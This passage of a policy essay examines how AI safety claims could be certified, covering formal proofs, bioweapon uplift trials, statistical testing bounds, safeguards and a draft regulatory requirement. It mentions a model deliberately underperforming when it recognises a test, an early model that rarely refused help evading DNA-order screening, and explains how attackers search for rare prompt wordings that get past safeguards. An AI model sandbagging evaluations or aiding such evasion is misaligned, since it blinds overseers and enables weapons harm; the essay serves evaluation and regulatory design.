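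Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, then accurate enough world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proving theorems much sooner than with modeling the world. AI clearly helps with proofs now, having proved properties of 123 software libraries in a few weeks. Ammann expects it to help experts write world models too, but wants people to audit the results.

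### Safeguarded AI in 2026

In another comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The most likely source of one was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It was originally meant to show that AI could control physical systems with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

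The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had cancelled a plan to develop specialized AI for this work because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the needed abilities. The £18 million set aside for that plan went to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

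Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

None of this shows that proofs about physical systems fail. ARIA says it moved the programme toward software because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. Some physical work also continues, including a project on drug supply chains and, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, research at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates like the one for the chemical store. Still, d is smallest in software, and the critics could reasonably say that they expected the move.

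Ammann also notes in the plan that as AI takes over the proving, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had already identified much the same difficulty.

### A proof about a car's duties

Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends a narrower kind of proof. A developer can prove that a car fulfills duties such as keeping a safe distance, but nobody can prove that it will never be in a crash, because another driver may hit it. Manheim relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules designed to keep a car that follows them from causing accidents.

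In a simplified example of one rule, two cars are driving at 20 meters per second, one behind the other. The rear car takes half a second to react and can slow by at least 5 meters per second every second. The front car can slow by at most 8 meters per second every second.

1. The front car needs at least 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop.
2. The rear car travels 10 meters before it reacts, and then needs at most 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop, which makes 50 in total.
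3. A gap of 25 meters is therefore enough.

A neural network can drive the car, while a few lines of simpler, proved code override any command that would make the gap too small. The proof covers this code and the rule, but not road conditions. If the rear car can brake at only 4 meters per second every second because of spilled oil, it needs 60 meters to stop but has only 50, so it hits the car in front even though it followed the rule as written.

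Manheim acknowledges that the guarantee assumes the sensors are correct, other road users obey the law and nothing extraordinary happens. Engineers would have to estimate the sensors' failure rate by ordinary testing, so this part of d remains. The proof is still valuable because it removes one cause of crashes and makes it easier to work out who is responsible for the rest. It doesn't show how many people will be hurt, so a regulator would still need accident statistics.

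This approach suits DNA synthesis fairly well. Manheim suggests a guarantee that the machine screened every order, a duty the manufacturer can fulfill even though nobody can define "harmful". For an AI system that might explain how to make a biological weapon, Manheim suggests a duty modeled on the laws against assisting in a biological attack, and concedes that it would be hard to formalize.

The comparison with driving is also weaker for a rule against helping to build weapons. A driving rule can assume that other people obey the law, since most do and the courts can deal with the rest. The weapons rule is needed because some people intend to break the law, so a proof that assumed everyone obeyed it would leave out the hazard.

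## Claims that a model cannot help build weapons

A claim about weapons has to cover people who intend to break the law. Written out in full, the claim that a model can't help them is:

For every user u in a group G, and every way w of using the model,

P(u succeeds with the model, used in way w) − P(u succeeds without it) ≤ δ

P is a probability, success means building a working weapon, and δ (delta) is the largest uplift the regulator will accept. Suppose a person's chance of success is 1 in 10,000 without the model and 3 in 10,000 with it. The chance has tripled, but the uplift in this formula is 2 in 10,000. If 5,000 such people tried, the model would lead to one additional success on average. A regulator should therefore choose δ with the likely number of attempts in mind, which nobody knows.

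### The terms of the claim

| Part of the claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| The model | Definable: the weights, plus any tools and safeguards |
| The group G | Definable for a trial, for example by a limit on laboratory experience, but nobody knows who might attempt an attack |
| Success | Nobody can safely measure it, so testers use harmless substitutes |
| Every way of using the model | Includes prompts, tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet |
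| The chance without the model | Measurable for a substitute task, but depends on what else people can use |
| δ | A policy choice |

How much a model helps depends on a person's chance of building a weapon without it, which is easy to overlook. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and a person's chance of building a weapon is 1 percent with either model and 0.01 percent with neither. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds nothing, because the person could use the other one, even though the two models together have raised the chance a hundredfold. A regulator can avoid this by requiring each company to compare its model with a baseline of ordinary internet access and no AI.

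A claim about "every user" is also much stronger than anything a trial measures, because trials compare group averages. If one person in 100 gains 50 percentage points from the model and the other 99 gain nothing, the average uplift is only half a point, even though that one person is the main concern.

A regulator could define several of these terms by specifying a fixed group, a substitute task and a list of permitted tools. The claim would then be precise enough to test but still not provable, because whether it is true depends on how people learn laboratory work, and no one has an accurate world model of that. This obstacle is different from Rice's theorem, which concerns claims that are already fully mathematical.

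### Trials with novices

The most direct evidence about uplift comes from trials that assign access to the model at random. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial in a real laboratory, run by the research organization Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, using a harmless substitute virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

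Of these people, 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the group with models (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

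This is far from showing that uplift is small. The trial can't rule out an uplift of about six percentage points, which would nearly double the internet group's success rate. At success rates this low, narrowing the uncertainty to plus or minus one point would take roughly 4,300 people in each group, nearly 60 times as many as took part. Even one point would be a lenient value for δ in the formula when the weapon could kill thousands.

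Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, although that gap could be due to chance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

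Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group would finish the central tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Both sets of predictions were far too high, which is a good reason not to let expert forecasts replace trials. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate.

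A second study found a large effect on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did against them.

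The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without models, while ten people from other fields alternated between the two from task to task. The effect is large enough that the incomplete randomization probably doesn't change the conclusion. But the participants answered questions about laboratory work rather than doing it.

### Why the laboratory result was so small

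One explanation for the difference is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. Working at SecureBio with the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing materials from a list, which needs analysis but no manual skill. In the original trial, 56 people in the group with models were counted as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so it seemed that about four in five had failed at the hands-on part.

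But many of the 56 had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41 percent, about twice the rate the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed later anyway, so on this evidence the hands-on rate was at most 41 percent.

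They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists from SecureBio argue that inexperience was never a reliable protection, because the simplest misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is expert judgment rather than measurement, and experts predicted the trial's results poorly. Still, their argument suggests that a regulator shouldn't treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models.

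Any certificate based on a trial may apply to a model that people have stopped using by the time anyone reads the result. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A mathematical proof about a program, by contrast, stays true of that program forever.

### Expert and automated tests

Developers can't wait for an eight-week trial before every release, so they rely heavily on quicker tests. Anthropic's tests mostly concern two thresholds, which it describes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model at the first, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

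Anthropic had teams of specialists work with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on two demanding research scenarios, and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

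These figures are estimates and opinions, not a comparison with teams that worked without the model. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. A regulator should ask this too, preferably before the test, because the developer can call almost any result acceptable if nobody has said in advance what would count as dangerous.

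Automated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used for its newest models. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results from seven academics, and because these are unpublished, the model can't recall them from its training data. Another measures how much of a laboratory procedure the model can carry out in a simulation, using harmless organisms.

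Scores like these can carry a certificate that the developer ran the test on the stated model. A model that predicts 21 experiments well is probably a useful research assistant, but no one has established how such a score relates to anyone's chance of building a weapon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run more tests with people, and commission independent risk assessments. The most recent automated CB-2 test that the review found dated from May 2026.

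### What 3,000 clean trials show

Some developers may prefer to claim something narrower, such as that their model almost never answers a dangerous request. Testers can at least attach a number to this claim by sampling. If the model safely handles 3,000 independent random requests, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. That figure comes from setting (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, the chance of a clean result when the true failure rate is p, equal to 5 percent:

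p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

Popular models receive an enormous number of requests, and a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 failures over ten million similar requests. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million requests would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

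The bound also assumes that the testers recognize every dangerous answer. If they relied on a filter like the one in Jin and colleagues' guardrail experiment, which caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, a test that found no dangerous answers would bound only the rate of failures the filter can detect. The bound on all failures would rise to about 0.185 percent, or 18,500 in ten million.

### Users who search for failures

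The bigger difficulty is that the bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Ordinary users' requests may be fairly similar to those, but requests from someone who wants a weapon need not be, because that person is looking for requests on which the model fails.

Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past the model's safeguards. Testers who try 3,000 random wordings have about a 3 percent chance of finding one that works. A determined user who wrote a program to try 300,000 would have a 95 percent chance. If that user then posted the successful wording online, everyone who copied it would succeed on the first attempt. The failures would no longer be independent, and one in 100,000 would be a poor estimate of how often the model gives dangerous help.

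Real attackers also do better than random guessing because they can learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. A developer can watch for and close accounts that make many suspicious attempts. This helps when the model runs on the developer's computers, but not when people have downloaded the weights.

There is a simple formula for how much protection the statistical bound keeps. If attackers choose each request at most k times as often as the testers' random sample would, then:

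attackers' failure rate ≤ k × testers' failure rate

If the bound is 0.1 percent and k is 10, attackers would succeed at most 1 percent of the time. If k is 1,000, the limit is 100 percent, so the test guarantees nothing. For an attacker who has found one rare wording and uses it every time, k is far above 1,000.

### Statistical certificates

Researchers have published useful but limited statistical certificates for language models. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to give a catastrophic answer at some point in a conversation. They link questions with similar meanings into a network and generate conversations by moving through it at random. They then test a sample of these conversations and calculate a confidence interval for the model's failure rate over all the conversations the network could produce. For the worst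 model, the lower end of the interval was as high as 70 percent.

This is a weaker kind of certificate than a checked proof, because a reader has to trust both the sampling and the grading of the answers. A proof that the test ran as described could remove the need to trust the sampling, but not the grading.

Statistical certificates are much better at showing danger than at ruling it out. A lower bound of 70 percent on the probability of harmful output in one kind of conversation is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but an upper bound of 0.1 percent would not rule out danger in other kinds of conversation. A regulator could therefore use these certificates to reject a model with some confidence, but should hesitate to approve one on that basis.

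### Why failed attempts prove little

A test in which a model fails to help shows only what one group of people got out of it with one set of methods. The two studies of novices give some idea of how much such a test can miss. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture for the model to analyze, although a picture may be the quickest way to show what has gone wrong. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were getting less help than the models could give.

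Someone more skilled may do better with the same model, as may someone who connects it to specialized software or continues its training on relevant material (*fine-tuning*). Developers can test for all of these, and a failure by well-funded experts who tried hard is better evidence that the model cannot help than a failure by beginners. But that evidence covers only the methods the experts knew. If somebody discovers a new method next year, it will work on any copy of the weights that people have kept.

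Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic notes that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned behavior. The same problem affects tests of biological ability, since a model that did poorly on purpose would look safer than it is. More generally, a model can have harmful behavior that appears only in circumstances no tester has tried.

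### Removing dangerous material from training data

If testing can't show that a model lacks an ability, a developer could try to keep the model from learning the relevant material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did worse on questions about that material and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

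The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This resistance matters most for models with public weights, because their users can remove most other safeguards.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine could look up what had been removed from its training data. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. A more capable model might be able to work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, and no one can test that by filtering a small model.

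Even if a certificate proves that the listed documents are absent from the dataset, concluding that the model can't help build a weapon requires judgment. Filtering still seems worth requiring for models with public weights, because an attacker would at least have to find the information and supply it to the model.

### What developers now say

In 2025, leading developers mostly said they couldn't be sure whether their strongest models could help build weapons; they don't claim that the models are unable to. According to its 2025 *System card*, Anthropic could not rule out significant uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it with stronger safeguards. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as having "High" capability in biology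 and chemistry. It later did the same for GPT-5.

Developers' wording became more direct in 2026. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It said "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic had written that the CB-2 judgment for the earlier Mythos 5 was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as High for biological and chemical capabilities.

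The closest thing to a claim of inability is about a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic describes the model's uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons as "limited", but adds that this is uncertain. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, about an older model, Google DeepMind similarly called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

A regulator who demanded a certificate of inability for the strongest models would therefore be asking developers to prove something they don't believe. Developers also no longer wait for certainty before they act. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections against CB-2 risks even though it had judged its model to be below that threshold, and proposes formal warning levels for such cases. Google DeepMind has taken a step in this direction by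 starting to assess and reduce some risks before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### Relying on safeguards

Developers do make claims about the whole system, including its safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Any claim that Fable is safe to release therefore depends on the safeguards, since its weights contain the same abilities as Mythos's.

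Safeguards can fail. In the computer-based study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The figure is weak evidence about Fable because it reflects participants' impressions of models from 2025. But it does show why a regulator needs to measure how well safeguards work instead of just confirming that they exist.

Developers can also change safeguards without changing the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests after Anthropic changed the safeguards in August 2026. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions but continued to bar areas such as virology and toxicology. The change was probably good for researchers, but any earlier measurement of how often the safeguards stopped a dangerous request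 would have needed repeating.

Access checks have a different weakness, because a check on qualifications might admit scientists whose use of a model could support weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) describes how Anthropic blocked scientists who were using Claude in this way. A safety claim that covers only novices would not apply to them.

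Outside testers can find faults in safeguards before release. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, including one with the separate filters that monitor requests for biological dangers switched off. The group wanted to know whether the model itself would refuse to help people evade the screening of DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. The versions with all their safeguards switched on had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault.

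## Writing a certification requirement

Regulators in other fields have tried to require proofs about software. In the 1980s the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) began drafting Defence Standard 00-55, on safety-critical software in military equipment. The standard gave a central role to *formal methods*, which use mathematics to specify and verify software. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* calls the 1989 release of the first draft controversial. MOD issued an interim version in 1991.

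### A defence standard that required proof

Even the interim version relied on more than proof. Its guidance volume, MOD's *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), has chapters on formal arguments, testing, hazard analysis and the role of an independent safety auditor. But proofs took a great deal of work. Even in the 2000s, with better tools, verifying the small seL4 kernel took 20 person-years.

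In January 2005, MOD brought in a new issue of 00-56, a companion standard to 00-55. Hamilton (2005) explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that the new issue stopped mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. This gave suppliers more flexibility, especially if they used off-the-shelf components. MOD declared 00-55 obsolete that April.

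The flexible approach left people unsure what to do. Jolliffe (2014) recalls in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that people expected 00-56 to explain how to develop and buy safety-related software, but several attempts at this guidance fell short. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards, and MOD decided to reissue it. The later version, MOD's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE)* (2021), is intended to be independent of any particular technology. It also exempts components that could not credibly contribute to a hazard, if MOD agrees.

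So MOD had trouble both when it prescribed a method and when it prescribed only a goal. *The Use of Formal Methods* suggests something in between, requiring objective properties of the software itself. It argues that nobody has reliably shown that a given method causes good software, since much depends on how well people apply it. For an AI agent, "use formal methods" would be a poor rule, because a developer could comply by proving something irrelevant. "Be safe" would be too vague for anyone to know what complies. "Prove that no payment exceeds its limit" is specific enough for a developer to follow, and will still make sense when the tools change.

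### What "proved" meant for VIPER

MOD also got into a dispute over what counts as a proof. Its scientists had designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses where a fault could kill people. VIPER went on sale in the late 1980s, billed as the first commercial microprocessor with a proven design.

The design had several levels, from a short specification of what each instruction does down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a proof assistant to show that the second level matched the first, and completed part of the next step. For the lower levels, the designers relied on arguments written by hand and on simulation. People disagreed about whether all of this together amounted to a proof or only the machine-checked steps did.

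Charter Technologies, a company that sold VIPER products, sued MOD in 1991, alleging that the claims about the proof had misled it. The company went out of business before a court decided the case.

A regulator can prevent this kind of dispute by requiring anyone who claims a proof to state where it starts and stops. For example, "proved from the payment rule down to the compiled program" makes clear that the proof doesn't cover the processor, while "proven safe" would mean different things to different readers.

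### How aviation and security standards credit proof

Aviation has a more successful rule, which allows proof without requiring it. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects under DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. Companies therefore had good reason to look for alternatives to testing. The standard's 1992 version mentioned formal methods, but applicants had to convince the authorities that a proof deserved credit, as *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) notes.

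A supplement called DO-333, issued with a new version of the standard in late 2011, finally explained how proofs can replace some tests. Some checks on testing measure how much of the code the tests have run, which makes no sense for a proof. The supplement replaces them with four others:

1. The proof covers each requirement fully, and someone has justified every assumption.
2. The requirements are complete, so they specify an output for every input.
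3. No output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on.
4. The program contains no code that serves none of the requirements.

All four checks would be useful for AI agents. Suppose a rule requires a payment gateway to approve payments below €600 and refuse those above €600. The developer could prove that the gateway does both, even though the rule doesn't cover a payment of exactly €600. The second check would find this gap. The fourth could find a forgotten debugging tool that lets an agent send email. DO-333 assigns the fourth check to review and other non-formal analysis because no practical formal tool finds all such code.

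Airbus has replaced some testing with proofs for parts of the software on its A380, A350 and A400M aircraft. It also checks that the compiler preserves what the engineers proved about the source code, and it still tests the integrated software. Even with this extra work, proving takes less effort than the tests it replaced, mainly because engineers can easily rerun the proofs after a change.

When the aircraft maker Dassault tried proofs on flight-control software, setting up the analysis took about a person-month, roughly as long as the manual check it replaced. The proofs therefore saved no time on the first release, but they saved about a person-month on each later one. AI developers update their products often, so they could benefit in the same way.

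NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* reports that companies and authorities were expected to need more guidance than DO-333 gave, and NASA paid for worked examples to help them. Formal methods also can't find every missing requirement, and Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in software already in use tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, has seven levels of assurance, and only the highest requires a formally verified design. Few products have reached that level, and most of those are small, such as data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The vendor normally pays a licensed laboratory to do the evaluation, and a national body issues the certificate.

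The level indicates how carefully the laboratory examined the product's security claims, not whether those claims are useful. Windows 2000, for example, received a level 4 certificate in 2002, but the requirements behind it assumed that users were not hostile. A buyer who looked only at the level would have missed that assumption, which wouldn't hold for a computer connected to the internet.

### What AI developers must do now

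The main AI rules and commitments in place by December 2026 call for developers to disclose information or supply evidence that people then judge, but none calls for a proof.

The EU AI Act requires evidence from providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which involves explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop being true. Stating these conditions resembles the aviation rule on assumptions, and a regulator could build on this part of the code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the company's EU and Californian duties in a single document.

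California mostly requires disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models must disclose their safety practices and report certain incidents, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Two laws signed in September 2026 add a system for approving outside auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, from 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits these laws cover. These audits assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A company could therefore pass an audit even if its model is dangerous in a way state law doesn't address.

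A software trade association opposed the two laws because separate state regimes could fragment regulation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia. Illinois goes further and requires major developers to have an annual independent audit. Certificates could reduce the duplication because a proof that is valid in California is also valid in Virginia, so the states would only have to agree on the specification.

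New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public won't be able to obtain these reports under the state's public records law. The act defines a catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Nobody could prove a theorem about those words, though a court can apply them to a particular case.

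The White House accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, calls for evidence about the companies' internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government is considering giving the accord legal force.

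OpenAI asks more of itself than any of these rules do. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that a second team member must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and that each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that regulators could also use safety cases to check whether a company meets safety requirements, which is again a request for evidence.

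In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil and colleagues propose making this kind of duty a legal one. Developers of high-risk AI would have to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. The evidence could concern the model's outputs, internal workings or training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. A developer could go ahead only once the evidence was good enough, whereas disclosure rules usually let it go ahead once it has published the right documents.

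OpenAI has since suggested something similar for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each agreed capability limit. The proposal doesn't specify the hard parts, which are the limits and how to pass the check.

### A draft requirement

The draft below adopts Wasil and colleagues' burden of proof, but requires the strongest evidence that each claim allows. It would apply to large developers, for example those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold New York uses.

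1. Before release, the developer lists the ways in which the system could cause serious harm, ranked by how much harm it expects from each. The regulator can add to the list.
2. For each item, the developer states the claims it relies on and what they leave out.
3. If a claim concerns code or a defined action, the developer supplies a proof that the regulator's checkers accept.
4. If a claim concerns a procedure, such as a test run, the developer supplies a cryptographic proof that the procedure took place. If this would be too expensive, it may use attestation.
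5. If a claim concerns the world outside the computer, the developer supplies empirical evidence, and independent reviewers publish an opinion on it. The developer and the regulator agree on what result would count as a failure before the tests begin.
6. The developer labels each claim "proved", "recorded" or "judged", according to which of the last three clauses applies.
7. If a claim lacks the required support, the developer switches off or restricts whatever depends on it.
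8. A certificate expires when the code, the model, the safeguards or an assumption changes.

OpenAI's guidelines for training make a good trial of the draft, because they include claims of every kind:

| Guideline | Label | What OpenAI would supply | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Proved | A proof about the software that pauses training | Alerts that the monitoring system never raises |
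| Nobody can alter the stored records of what agents did | Recorded | Cryptographic commitments, published as the records accumulate | Actions that nobody recorded |
| The monitoring system catches known kinds of misbehavior | Judged | Tests with planted misbehavior | New kinds of misbehavior |

The pause can be written as an exact claim. Let T be the time allowed for acknowledging an alert and D the time allowed for stopping:

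For every priority alert raised at time t, if nobody acknowledges it by t + T, no training step runs after t + T + D.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* states that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so the time limit D could be about that long. The proof would assume that the network delivers the order on time, so engineers would have to measure delivery times. The proof also couldn't show that the person who acknowledged an alert had read it.

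### Who writes, checks and pays

The specification matters most, so the developer shouldn't control it. The developer knows its system best and can write the first draft, but definitions of common terms such as "payment" should come from a public library that the regulator maintains. An outside reviewer should then try to describe a harmful action that the specification allows, much as OpenAI's dissenting report is meant to expose flaws in a safety case. The reviewer could also put old bugs back into the code to see whether the specification rules them out, as the Signal team did.

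If the developer publishes the program, the specification and the proof, anyone can check the proof. If the code is secret, the regulator has to run the check on the developer's premises, and the public has to trust the regulator.

Developers should pay for the review, since they profit from the product, but they shouldn't choose the reviewers. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, with outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, that includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These safeguards help, but it would be better for developers to pay a fee to the regulator, which would then assign the reviewers.

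The fee need not be large compared with the cost of building a frontier model. If two people each spent 54 days reading a specification as long as the one for Signal, at $2,000 a day, the bill would be $216,000. Finding enough qualified people may be harder. New York has set up an office to run its registration system, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a separate team will enforce the law. Offices like these could run a proof checker fairly easily, but they would need specialists to read specifications, and states could share those specialists.

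### When there is no certificate

A claim counts as unsupported if its proof is missing or fails the check, so the regulator should limit whatever depends on the claim. For instance, a developer that can't prove an agent's sandbox is secure could still sell the agent without internet access or stored passwords.

A fine alone would be too weak. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, and might well decide that paying the fine is cheaper than delaying a product.

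A strict rule could force a developer to withdraw a useful product whose proof is nearly finished, so the regulator could grant a public waiver for up to a year if the developer supplies thorough tests in the meantime. It should refuse a second waiver for the same claim unless the developer can show real progress, or waivers will become the normal way to comply.

### How developers could weaken the rule

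The easiest way for a developer to meet a proof requirement is to claim less. Suppose an agent has 40 tools and the developer proves that 12 of them can't send data outside the company. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover the other 28, which the agent can still use. The Windows 2000 certificate had a similar weakness because its requirements left out the attackers who mattered most.

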